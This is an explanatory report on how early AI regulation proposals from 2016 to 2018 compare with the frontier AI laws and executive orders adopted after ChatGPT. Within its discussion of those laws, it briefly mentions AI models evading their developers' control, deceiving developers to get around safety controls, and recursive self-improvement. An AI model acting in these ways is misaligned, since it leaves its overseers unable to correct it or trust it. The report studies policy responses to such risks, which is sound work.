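# Early AI Regulation Proposals and the Problems That Actually Arose

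## The early proposals, the problems that arose and how to compare them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with machines that do things people use intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or planning a route. Writers have proposed ways to govern it since the 1960s, when it was a small research field. Proposals multiplied in the 2010s, as parliaments held inquiries, lawyers designed agencies and liability rules, experts answered polls on when machines might match human ability, and AI researchers wrote scenarios of deliberate attacks. In November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could draft an essay, correct a computer program or explain a contract. Within a year, governments were writing rules for a kind of system that few of the earlier writers had seen.

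How well the early debate on AI regulation anticipated later problems depends on which proposals one reads, what one takes those problems to have been, and how close a match one requires before giving an author credit. This makes it rather hard to check the common account that the debate was about the wrong things. According to that account, the debate was about jobs lost to robots, the ownership of machine-made works and whether a robot could be a person in law, while nobody asked what the most capable systems might be able to do, who might misuse them or how to test them. Here, an early proposal is a proposal for governing AI published before ChatGPT's release. Proposals from 2019 onwards need to be marked separately as late, because large language models existed by then and authors could look at them directly.

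### From single-task systems to general-purpose models

For most of the field's history, an AI system could do only one job, such as filtering spam or playing chess. Robots were similar. A welding arm had a clear maker, owner, location and purpose. The regulator's task therefore seemed familiar. If a bank's scoring program turned down the wrong applicants, lending law already applied to the bank, and if a machine injured a worker, the law already had rules about employers and manufacturers. An author who took such machines as the model of AI would naturally ask who pays when one goes wrong.

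Large language models do not fit that picture. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) explains that a developer trains such a model on a very large body of text, usually just to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The model can then answer questions, translate, summarise and write code, although nobody wrote a separate program for any of these tasks. Researchers call it a foundation model. A plainer term is general-purpose model, meaning an AI model that can do many kinds of task and serve as the basis for many products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

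The difference matters for law because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list in advance all the uses its customers will invent. The company may not know the person who uses its model to do harm. Deliberately using an AI system to cause harm is called misuse, as opposed to an accident or behaviour that nobody intended. Because the model's abilities come from training rather than a specification, the company has to test the model to find out what it can do. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, especially before release.

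In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs, but it withheld the full version until that November for fear of misuse. GPT-3 followed in 2020 and could take on a new task from a few examples in its prompt. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, let people chat with a descendant of GPT-3, and the more capable GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Two years later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named frontier models from eight companies, three of them Chinese. By then developers were turning models into agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. By the end of 2026 agents could often finish software work that would take a skilled programmer a day, and models from Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

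### What American law took up after 2022

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published eight months after ChatGPT's release, argued for regulating AI models themselves and not only their uses. It had 24 authors, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes. The paper described three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can arise without warning and go undetected, misuse is hard to stop once a model is in wide use, and capabilities spread quickly from one developer to others. It called for safety standards, for registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building, and for enforcement, possibly through licences. The proposed standards included a risk assessment before release, scrutiny by outside experts and monitoring after release. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have capabilities of the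 severity they feared, so their argument rested on what the next generation might do.

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), wrote the same concern into federal policy. Its key term, "dual-use foundation model", meant a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), that performs well, or could easily be altered to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were substantially lowering the barrier for a non-expert to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control by deception.

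Companies building such models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which a dedicated team tries to make the model do harm. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This is a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the amount of calculation used in training. The order addressed dangerous capability, misuse and testing, but it did not make a model's release depend on the test results. It also dealt at length with fraud, discrimination, privacy, working conditions and intellectual property, which were still current concerns when it was issued.

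President Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, but government specialists continued to test AI models. Britain had set up an AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The United States created its own soon after, which is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models for national security risks before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The institutes come closest to dealing only with testing, of all the bodies and rules that followed ChatGPT. They measure dangerous capabilities and the scope for misuse, and developers take part voluntarily.

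In June 2026 the same administration partly reversed course. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly denies any authority for mandatory licensing. It selects models by their measured capabilities rather than by the size of the training run, as the 2023 order did, but it covers only cyber risk. Mondaq calls the order a notable departure for this administration and attributes the change to the capabilities of newly emerging frontier models.

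The binding rules came from the states, and the first attempt failed. California's Senate Bill 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the Washington University Law Review, describes how the bill required risk assessments and the means to shut a model down completely, and created a Board of Frontier Models to supervise compliance. The bill mainly targeted dangerous capability. Critics doubted that companies would assess themselves honestly, and feared it would harm start-ups and developers who publish their models openly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that small specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting.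 He did not dismiss the danger, and wrote that "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe."

Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must arise in one of three ways:

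- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they identify and reduce such risks. Each new frontier model must have a public transparency report, which for these large developers must summarise the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law therefore addresses dangerous capability and incident reporting directly, and misuse through the clause on weapons. It is weaker on testing than it may look, because a company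 must disclose how it tests and what it found, but its model doesn't have to pass any test.

New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025 and was later amended, follows the same pattern, as does Illinois's Senate Bill 315 of July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory template. Illinois went further by requiring independent safety audits, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state to do so. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors check whether a company has followed its own published standards. These audits therefore don't show whether the standards themselves are adequate.

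The federal version is only a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state laws. All four use the threshold of 10^26 operations. They differ mainly in how fast a developer must report, who checks its work and what the penalties are for a breach.

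| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force | Enacted | In force from January 2027 | Discussion draft |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it threatens life | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if it threatens life |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year | Every six months, by a licensed body |
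| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation, counted daily |

The draft would also bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, which would suspend much of the three state laws. Congress has been more divided over who should regulate AI than over what to regulate. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. LawAI, a legal research institute, judged the Obernolte–Trahan draft the best federal attempt so far but advised against passing it as written, partly because of its effect on state law. Senate negotiators then worked on their own text. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that this text contained a duty of care for AI companies, a power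 to block unsafe models and another override of state laws. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

After Democrats won the Senate in the November elections, they began debating how to set guardrails for AI quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). A letter of 19 November from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) asked the next majority leader for independent evaluation of models, measures against cyber and biological risks, and a select committee on AI. It also asked colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. By the end of November, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models, while the European Union's AI Act of 2024 already included duties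 on general-purpose models.

### Why laws, incidents and headlines give different answers

Dangerous capability, misuse and testing were only some of the problems that arose, and the group of laws concerned with them was fairly small. Bommasani and colleagues report that legislators in most American states introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024 alone. The laws they cite as examples have nothing to do with weapons or loss of control. Utah required chatbots to identify themselves as artificial, California required watermarks in AI-generated media, and Colorado imposed a duty of care on those who build or deploy systems that might discriminate.

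Newsom wrote in his veto message that, in the thirty days before he vetoed the one bill on frontier models, he had signed more than a dozen others on "specific, known risks". A count of California's AI statutes at the end of 2024 would have shown an active legislature, but none of those statutes regulated frontier models.

Congress shows the same tendency. In May 2025 it enacted the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. A bill allowing victims of sexual deepfakes to sue passed the Senate in January 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026), while one against deceptive election deepfakes had only been introduced by June. The Future of Privacy Forum counts five major federal bills on chatbots. Laws accumulate where the harm is easy to picture, the victims are identifiable and no large interest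 group objects. They are therefore a reasonable guide to what legislators can agree on but a poor one to what is most dangerous.

Incident databases collect reports of harm. The best known, the AI Incident Database, opened to the public in 2020. Volunteers and editors gather news articles about harm or near-harm involving AI and group the articles on each event into a single entry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a second collection, which uses software to scan the world's news. Older entries include crashes of cars under driver-assistance software, arrests of innocent people after false face recognition matches, and a recruitment tool that marked down women. Since 2023, a large share of new entries have involved fraud with cloned voices and faces, fake sexual images and harmful conversations with chatbots. In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong paid out about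 $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey that draws on the AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents in 2024, up by more than half from 2023.

An incident enters the database when a journalist hears of it and can tell that AI was involved, so events are most likely to be included if they happen in English-speaking countries, have pictures or involve a famous company. A program that refuses thousands of loans without publicity may produce one entry or none. A rise in the count can reflect more harm, more use of AI or more reporters covering it. The total also means little because the entries vary so much in severity, with a death counting the same as a clumsy fake photograph of a politician.

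A count of incidents is nearly useless for judging the dangers that the frontier laws address, because a rare catastrophe scores zero in every year before it happens. Few entries come near California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, but this does not show whether the legislature was right. The official record will also be narrow. Most of the critical safety incidents listed in AGORA's text of SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic harm that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The Hong Kong fraud would not qualify. California's first annual summary of reports on these incidents is due from January 2027.

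Headlines and election campaigns emphasise yet another set of problems. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters in the 2026 midterms said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combines two subjects that voters may view separately, since a person can resent a data centre for its effect on electricity bills without considering what its models can do. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper listed young people's first jobs, energy bills and farmers' water before catastrophic risk. On this evidence, work is as current an issue as any in the frontier laws.

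There are at least three defensible lists of the problems that arose, and an early author may do well on one and badly on another. Someone who warned in 2016 about biased scoring programs anticipated a good deal of later state law and a steady stream of incidents, but nothing in SB 53. The accusation against the early debate is that it missed dangerous capabilities, misuse and testing. The frontier laws and the institutes are the right standard for judging that accusation, but a poor one for deciding whether the early authors were wasting their time. The frontier laws are also largely forecasts, so an author who matches them has agreed with the legislators of 2025 about what to fear, which is a weaker achievement than predicting an event.

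### A four-part test of anticipation

"They saw it coming" can mean several things. Four questions separate them, and each needs its own answer.

An early proposal identified **the problem** if it named a harm or difficulty that later law addressed. A general remark that AI may be dangerous is too vague to count, because nothing could contradict it. A statement that AI could help untrained people make a biological weapon counts, because Executive Order 14110 and the state laws name that danger.

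The **mechanism** criterion is whether the author described how the harm would come about. In the later laws, the mechanism is roughly that a company trains one model on broad data, the model acquires abilities that nobody specifically put there, and then either a user uses those abilities to cause harm or the model itself gets out of control. An author who expected a cyberattack from a purpose-built military program predicted the right harm but a different mechanism.

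**The object.** Did the author pick out what legislators later chose to regulate, the general-purpose model and the company that develops it, rather than the robot, its owner, the user, or a particular application such as medicine or driving? This is probably the hardest of the four criteria to meet for anyone writing before 2019, and it is the most disputed. Newsom's veto rested partly on the view that risk lies in the setting where a system is used, and anyone who holds that view will not fault an early proposal for regulating applications.

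A proposal's **remedy** scores high if it resembles a measure that governments later adopted. So far, these measures are evaluation before release, published safety frameworks, incident reports, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The United States has not adopted compulsory licensing of models, so an early author who asked for licences scores low here for now, but would score higher if Congress passed something like the Senate negotiators' proposed power to block a release. This score reflects politics as much as insight, because legislatures sometimes adopt bad remedies and reject good ones.

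Giving a proposal one overall mark would mislead, as a real case shows. Before ChatGPT existed, researchers set a drug discovery program to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be as deadly or deadlier. Anderljung and colleagues cite the experiment as a sign that dangerous capabilities are beginning to appear, but their proposal excludes such programs because narrow models of that kind call for more targeted regulation. Someone who had drafted AI rules based on that experiment would have been right about the problem and wrong about the object. They would have been partly right about the mechanism, since a useful tool did turn out to have a harmful use, although an expert had to run it. Whether they were right about the remedy would depend on the rules. Controls on access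 to chemical design software would not resemble SB 53, but a duty to test software for dangerous uses before release would resemble it a good deal.

The date affects how much credit each answer deserves. Singling out large language models would be remarkable in a proposal from 2014, but less so in one from 2020, when its author could try them out.

A proposal can be right on all four counts without influencing lawmakers, and a mistaken one can shape a statute because its author advised the committee. Resemblance between a proposal and a law is weak evidence of influence. Aviation and medicine have had incident reporting systems for decades, so two people who both propose one for AI may never have heard of each other. Showing influence takes more direct evidence, such as a citation in a legislative record, borrowed wording, or the same person serving as author and adviser. Few early proposals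 have left evidence this clear, but SB 53 provides an example from the later period. In its opening findings, the legislature credits the Joint California Policy Working Group, which produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, with recommending sound principles.

### Hindsight bias and the warnings that failed

Anyone who applies this test in 2026 already knows which problems arose, so their judgement is subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some readers nothing about the result and told others that one of the four had happened. Readers who were told an outcome rated it as more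 likely than the uninformed readers did, whichever outcome it was. The effect persisted when he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result.

The bias can distort a history of AI policy in two ways. It can make the early authors look foolish for not writing about general-purpose models, whose arrival now seems obvious. It can also make them look prescient. A reader may connect a 2016 line about "unpredictable behaviour in autonomous systems" with everything that has happened since, when the author was thinking of a self-driving car in heavy rain. Taking the four questions one at a time gives some protection, because the reader has to find the words that name the mechanism or the object. It also helps to check what else the document predicted, and with how much emphasis.

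Judging whether the people who issued successful warnings knew something requires counting the warnings that came to nothing. Suppose that 200 distinct warnings about AI each have a one-in-ten chance of coming true. About 20 will come true, and if the warnings are independent, the chance that none does is less than one in a billion, so somebody is almost certain to be right. A historian who quotes only the 20 successes can make their authors look foresighted even if everyone was guessing. The same holds within a single document. A report that lists 40 risks, three of which materialise, has shown less foresight than one that lists four and gets two right, although the longer report has more hits.

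Warnings that proved wrong are harder to find than those that proved right, because people keep citing the accurate documents and forget the rest. A search that works backwards from today's problems will therefore mostly find successful predictions. It is safer to start with a set of early documents, chosen without regard to their accuracy, and identify every prediction in each one.

It is also hard to decide when a warning has failed. Many warnings had no date, so they could always turn out to be early rather than wrong. In other cases, people may have prevented the harm by heeding the warning, and the author then deserves credit even though the prediction did not come true. Both kinds of case should be counted as open. But if every missed prediction could be counted as open, no warning would ever fail. Counting one as open should therefore require evidence, either a stated time that has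 not yet run out or a specific measure that somebody took and that could plausibly have prevented the harm.

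## What parliaments and governments proposed, 2016 to 2018

On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robots that is now the best-remembered official text from the early debate. It became famous for the idea of "electronic persons", robots with a legal status of their own. Critics of the debate often cite it as proof that legislators were worrying about the wrong things.

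The Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, but it can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so. The Commission must give reasons if it declines. The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics in January 2015. Its rapporteur, the member responsible for drafting, was Mady Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg. Delvaux presented a first draft, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), on 31 May 2016. The committee and then the full Parliament changed it a good deal.

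The final text opens with a long preamble of "recitals", which give its reasons, followed by 68 numbered paragraphs. Eleven paragraphs deal with liability, seven with vehicles and drones, six with education and employment, and one with intellectual property. Electronic persons appear in one of six options listed in a single paragraph.

### The 2017 resolution, clause by clause

In the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), members first asked the Commission to define a smart robot by five characteristics:

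- it gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and analyses those data;
- it learns from experience and interaction (an optional criterion);
- it has "at least a minor physical support";
- it adapts its behaviour to its environment;
- it is not alive in the biological sense.

A chatbot can meet all of these requirements except a physical support. If the server it runs on counted as one, the requirement would exclude no computer program. Members also asked for a definition of "autonomous systems", which might have covered software, but they listed no characteristics for such systems and attached no duties to them.

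The definition did not fit all the robots in the draft. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study the committee commissioned, Nevejans (2016) pointed out that surgeons operate most surgical robots by remote control and pilots fly most drones. These machines are not autonomous, yet the draft had paragraphs on both kinds.

Members also wanted an EU-wide **register** of advanced robots, limited to the categories that needed one. A later paragraph would have linked each robot's registration number to its compensation fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could find out who would pay for damage and up to what limit. Anderljung and colleagues also proposed registration in 2023, but so that regulators could see what companies were building. Michał Boni, speaking for the civil liberties committee, came close to that idea in the debate on the eve of the vote. According to the record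 of the European Parliament (2017), he called for "the possibility to register all artificial intelligence and have it monitored", which would have covered chatbots as well as robots. In the same speech he said that this was not the time for strong regulation.

The proposed European agency for robotics and artificial intelligence would have employed regulators and outside experts to monitor applications, identify standards, recommend rules and report to the Parliament every year. Because it was meant for AI as well as robotics, it could have covered chatbots. Members did not ask for it to have the power to inspect products or stop their sale.

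On intellectual property, members asked only for the same approach across sectors and technologies. On jobs, they asked the Commission to monitor which fields were gaining and losing work because of robots, and to study how different scenarios would affect social security. Neither request depends much on how a robot is defined, but neither would have placed a duty on the maker of a chatbot.

**Liability** was the text's main subject. Members feared that a robot that kept learning after its sale would behave unpredictably, so that a victim could not trace the damage to a defect or a careless person. They asked the Commission to choose between strict liability, meaning responsibility for harm without proof of fault, and a "risk management" approach, which holds responsible the person best able to reduce the risk. Producers or owners might have to buy insurance, as car owners do, with a fund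 to cover uninsured cases. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund might have their liability limited.

This scheme suits accidents such as a delivery robot knocking someone over, but it would work less well for a general-purpose model. A single model serves millions of users at once, so there is no individual machine to number and insure. Insurance also pays only after the harm is done, so it offers little protection against catastrophes on the scale that California's Senate Bill 53 addresses.

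The most famous proposal, in paragraph 59(f), asks the Commission to consider "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run" when it assesses the effects of a future law. The most sophisticated autonomous robots could then become **electronic persons** responsible for making good the damage they cause. Members wrote elsewhere in the text that, for the present, responsibility must lie with a human. Nevejans had urged the committee to resist a legal personality inspired by science fiction. The Commission never proposed one. The roboticist Alan Winfield thought the idea "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist". In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017), he regretted that headlines about it had drawn attention away from proposals he considered more useful, on transparency, safety standards and a code of conduct for engineers.

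Finally, members asked for a law on the legal questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, a period ending between 2027 and 2032. Nevejans approved of looking that far ahead, but warned that a law could only take account of foreseeable progress and that one discovery, such as a tiny, long-lasting energy source for microscopic robots, might change the field. Four months after the vote, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design that large language models are based on. ChatGPT appeared less than six years after the vote.

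### The passages that do reach a chatbot

Members tended to write "AI" or "intelligent machines" when they stated a principle, and "robots" when they proposed a practical measure such as a register, an insurance policy or a recording device. The principles therefore cover much of the technology that came later, but most of the practical measures do not.

Paragraph 12 is the clearest example. Members wrote that it should always be possible to give the reasons for any decision taken with the help of AI that substantially affects someone's life, and to reduce the system's computations to a form people can understand. This applies to a language model that sorts job applications as much as to an older scoring program. Nobody can yet explain a large language model's computations that completely, so enacting the paragraph as written would probably have kept such models out of hiring and lending.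 In the same paragraph, members asked that advanced robots, but not other AI systems, have a "black box" to record their operations and the logic behind their decisions.

One recital names machine learning and the difficulty of ensuring non-discrimination, due process and transparency when machines help to make decisions. The committee amendments in the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016) show that the liberal members Marietje Schaake, Matthijs van Miltenburg and Kaja Kallas, later prime minister of Estonia, proposed adding it to Delvaux's draft. Schaake and her colleagues also tried, unsuccessfully, to delete the opening recital about Frankenstein's monster and the Golem. Another recital describes machines that choose whom to deal with, negotiate terms and conclude contracts, a description that fits today's software agents better than it fitted any robot of 2017.

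The passage on emotional attachment was particularly accurate about later problems. Members asked for special attention to the bonds that people, especially children, the elderly and people with disabilities, might form with robots, and to the serious emotional or physical effects of those bonds. In the draft, Delvaux had raised the matter only in the explanatory statement, in connection with care robots. Harmful conversations with chatbots now regularly lead to incident reports and bills. The members were right about the harm and about one of the most vulnerable groups, but they expected the companion to be a physical robot. The annex also contains a model "licence" for designers, which requires robots to be identifiable as robots when they deal with people. Utah later set a similar requirement for chatbots.

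In another recital, members warned that robotics could leave much of society's wealth and power with a small group of people. They proposed little to prevent this beyond open standards that would keep customers from becoming dependent on one company's system. They mentioned the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term" in only one sentence. In two related paragraphs, they called for research into long-term risks and for human control over intelligent machines "at all times", but they did not say how to ensure that control.

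The members also addressed misuse and testing, but as they apply to robots. They wanted the EU's rules on trade in dual-use goods, which have civilian and military applications, to cover robotics. The model licence for users forbids turning a robot into a weapon. Designers would have to build in kill switches and get a research ethics committee's approval before trying a robot in a real environment, and technologies would reach the market only "after appropriate safety evaluations". Most of the discussion of testing, however, concerns where companies may try out robots on streets and roads. The members wanted to know whether a machine would do its job safely among people, whereas an evaluation of a frontier model also has to establish what jobs the model can do.

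### What changed between the draft and the vote

| | Draft, May 2016 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beyond human ability | Possible "within the space of a few decades", with a risk to human control and perhaps survival | Possible "in the long-term" |
| Works made by machines | Criteria for copyright | A general approach to intellectual property |
| Lost jobs | Serious consideration of a basic income; companies to disclose their use of robots | Monitoring of job trends; study of social security |
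| Liability | Strict liability as the rule | A choice between strict liability and risk management |
| Electronic persons | "Specific rights and obligations" | Responsibility for damage, "in the long run" |
| European agency | A call to create it | A request to consider it |
| Later revision | An update once robots become more autonomous than anyone could predict | No such request |

Much of this happened in committee. *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), dated 27 January, no longer contained the draft's warning about human survival, its copyright criteria or its preference for strict liability. The committee had also cut a sentence promising "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term, which several members, including Delvaux, had moved to delete.

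One of its changes concerned responsibility for robots that learn or act by themselves. Under the draft, the more a robot could do so, the less responsibility other parties would bear, apart from whoever had taught it. The revised version says that greater autonomy increases the responsibility of the robot's trainer. This is closer to the later idea of regulating the company that trains a model, although "trainer" here could also mean a customer who teaches a robot its tasks.

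Delvaux's draft suggested that companies report how much robots contributed to their results, for the purposes of taxation and social security, but it did not propose a robot tax. A Greek member, Eleftherios Synadinos, then proposed examining a tax on robots' work, or a fee for using them, to fund retraining for workers who had lost their jobs. The committee adopted his wording almost unchanged, but the full Parliament rejected it. Prodhan (2017) reported for Reuters that the International Federation of Robotics welcomed the decision and said such a tax would have harmed competitiveness and employment.

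The committee also kept a call to debate a basic income, but the full Parliament rejected it. Delvaux had asked members not to end the discussion before it began. After the vote she blamed a "coalition of the right", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017). It is therefore misleading to treat the resolution as mainly an expression of fears about jobs, since the majority removed the two boldest proposals on that subject.

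The resolution passed easily on either reported count, but sources disagree on the final vote. Prodhan, Agence Europe and a European Parliament press release give 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. The Parliament's online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions. Parltrack, a website that tracks the Parliament's work, has the same figures as the summary but copies it word for word, so it adds no independent support. The 396 figure is safer because it comes from reports made at the time, though the journalists may all have taken it from the press release.

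### Washington, London and Beijing

On 12 October 2016, while the European committee was still working on its amendments, the White House and a committee of the British House of Commons each published a report on AI. The American report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. The report followed public workshops and a call for comments, in which most respondents thought broad regulation of AI research or practice unwise for now. The council agreed to rely on existing regulators, such as those for cars and aircraft, and to ask in each case whether AI increased or reduced a risk. It recommended developing AI safety engineering as a profession, and it expected AI to help both attackers and defenders in cybersecurity.

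The council also considered machines with general, human-like ability. It accepted the prevailing expert view that these were at least decades away, and concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little influence on current policy. It reasoned that the government should do much the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety risks already visible, and fund long-term research. But it also recommended watching for milestones that might foreshadow a leap in capability, and asked companies to keep the government informed of their progress towards them. Two of the possible milestones are fair descriptions of what made GPT-3 remarkable four years later. One was a single system able to handle a widening range of loosely defined tasks, and the other was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned in one task to another.

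The companion *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, published the same day, went further. It made safety and security one of its seven strategies, and measurement through standards and benchmarks another. A short passage on long-term safety considered recursive self-improvement, in which software might repeatedly rewrite and improve itself. The plan called for research into systems that check their own behaviour against their designers' goals, and into ways of confining a system while people evaluate it. Ten years later, senators were discussing whether to ban recursive self-improvement.

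The White House's third report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, followed in December and was about work. It cited estimates that automation threatened between 9 and 47 per cent of American jobs over the following decade or two. It calculated that 83 per cent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure, against 4 per cent of those paying more than $40. On these figures, low-paid workers were much more exposed than professionals such as programmers and lawyers. The report also calculated that self-driving vehicles could threaten or change between 2.2 and 3.1 million jobs. It recommended education, retraining and a stronger safety net.

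The Commons Science and Technology Committee, in *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, thought it too soon for rules covering the whole field, but wanted scrutiny of the ethical and legal questions to begin at once. It proposed a standing commission on AI, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. Its witnesses did not agree on the balance of job losses and gains, and the committee criticised the government for having no digital skills strategy. It also asked for ways to verify that a system works as intended and does not behave in unwanted ways, whether through accident or malice. This is close to what testing later came to mean, except that it assumes someone has specified what the system is for. None of its recommendations dealt with machines that surpass human ability.

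Cath, Wachter and colleagues compared the White House and Commons reports with the European draft in *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (2018). They judged that all three adequately covered a range of ethical, social and economic subjects, but that none offered an overall political vision or long-term strategy for the kind of society AI should serve. They proposed an international council on AI and data ethics, with human dignity as the guiding value. Their comparison is a useful check on hindsight because they were specialists reading the reports closely when they were new, and the absence of rules on dangerous capabilities was not their main complaint.

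China's State Council issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. The plan is chiefly industrial and aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It proposes retraining and lifelong learning to deal with AI's effects on jobs. The State Council wanted supervision to cover the design of algorithms as well as their use, and called for systematic testing methods, shared testing platforms, safety certification and a system of monitoring and early warning. It aimed to have a first body of AI laws and the ability to assess AI safety by 2025. It also promised penalties for abusing data and invading privacy. The plan mentions long-term risk only briefly, in a call for international study of problems such as robots turning against human purposes.

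The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was the last of these bodies to report. It published *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?* in April 2018, after receiving more than 200 written submissions, and made 74 recommendations. It rejected general AI regulation as inappropriate at that stage and suggested a voluntary code of five principles, one of which would deny AI any autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. It wanted better retraining for workers whose jobs would change and a review of whether existing liability law was adequate. The committee also opposed using any system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless the system could give a satisfactory explanation of its decisions. The European Parliament had made a very similar demand.

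Misuse is more prominent in the Lords report than in its predecessors. The committee drew on a long study of malicious uses of AI that researchers had published two months earlier. The peers recommended that applicants for research grants show they had considered how others might misuse their work, and asked for urgent research into the use of AI to mislead public opinion. Even so, they concentrated on systems built for particular tasks. OpenAI released the first GPT model that June, after the report came out.

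### How the texts score

These documents score quite differently on the four questions about problem, mechanism, object and remedy. The standard is the frontier laws, so the White House's December report, which dealt with work, scores zero on all four. The October entry includes the research plan published the same day.

| | Problem | Mechanism | Object | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, October 2016 | Yes: cyberattack, loss of control | Partly: one system with widening abilities | Mostly no: products under existing regulators | Partly: progress reports, confinement during tests |
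| House of Commons, 2016 | Partly: malicious or unwanted behaviour | No | No | Partly: verification |
| European Parliament, 2017 | Partly: human control, weapons | No: robots that learn after sale | No: machines with bodies | Partly: safety evaluations, kill switches |
| China, 2017 | Partly: safety in general terms | No | Partly: design as well as use | Yes: testing, certification, early warning |
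| House of Lords, 2018 | Yes: cyberattack | Partly: misuse of capable tools | No: uses and sectors | Little: a voluntary code |

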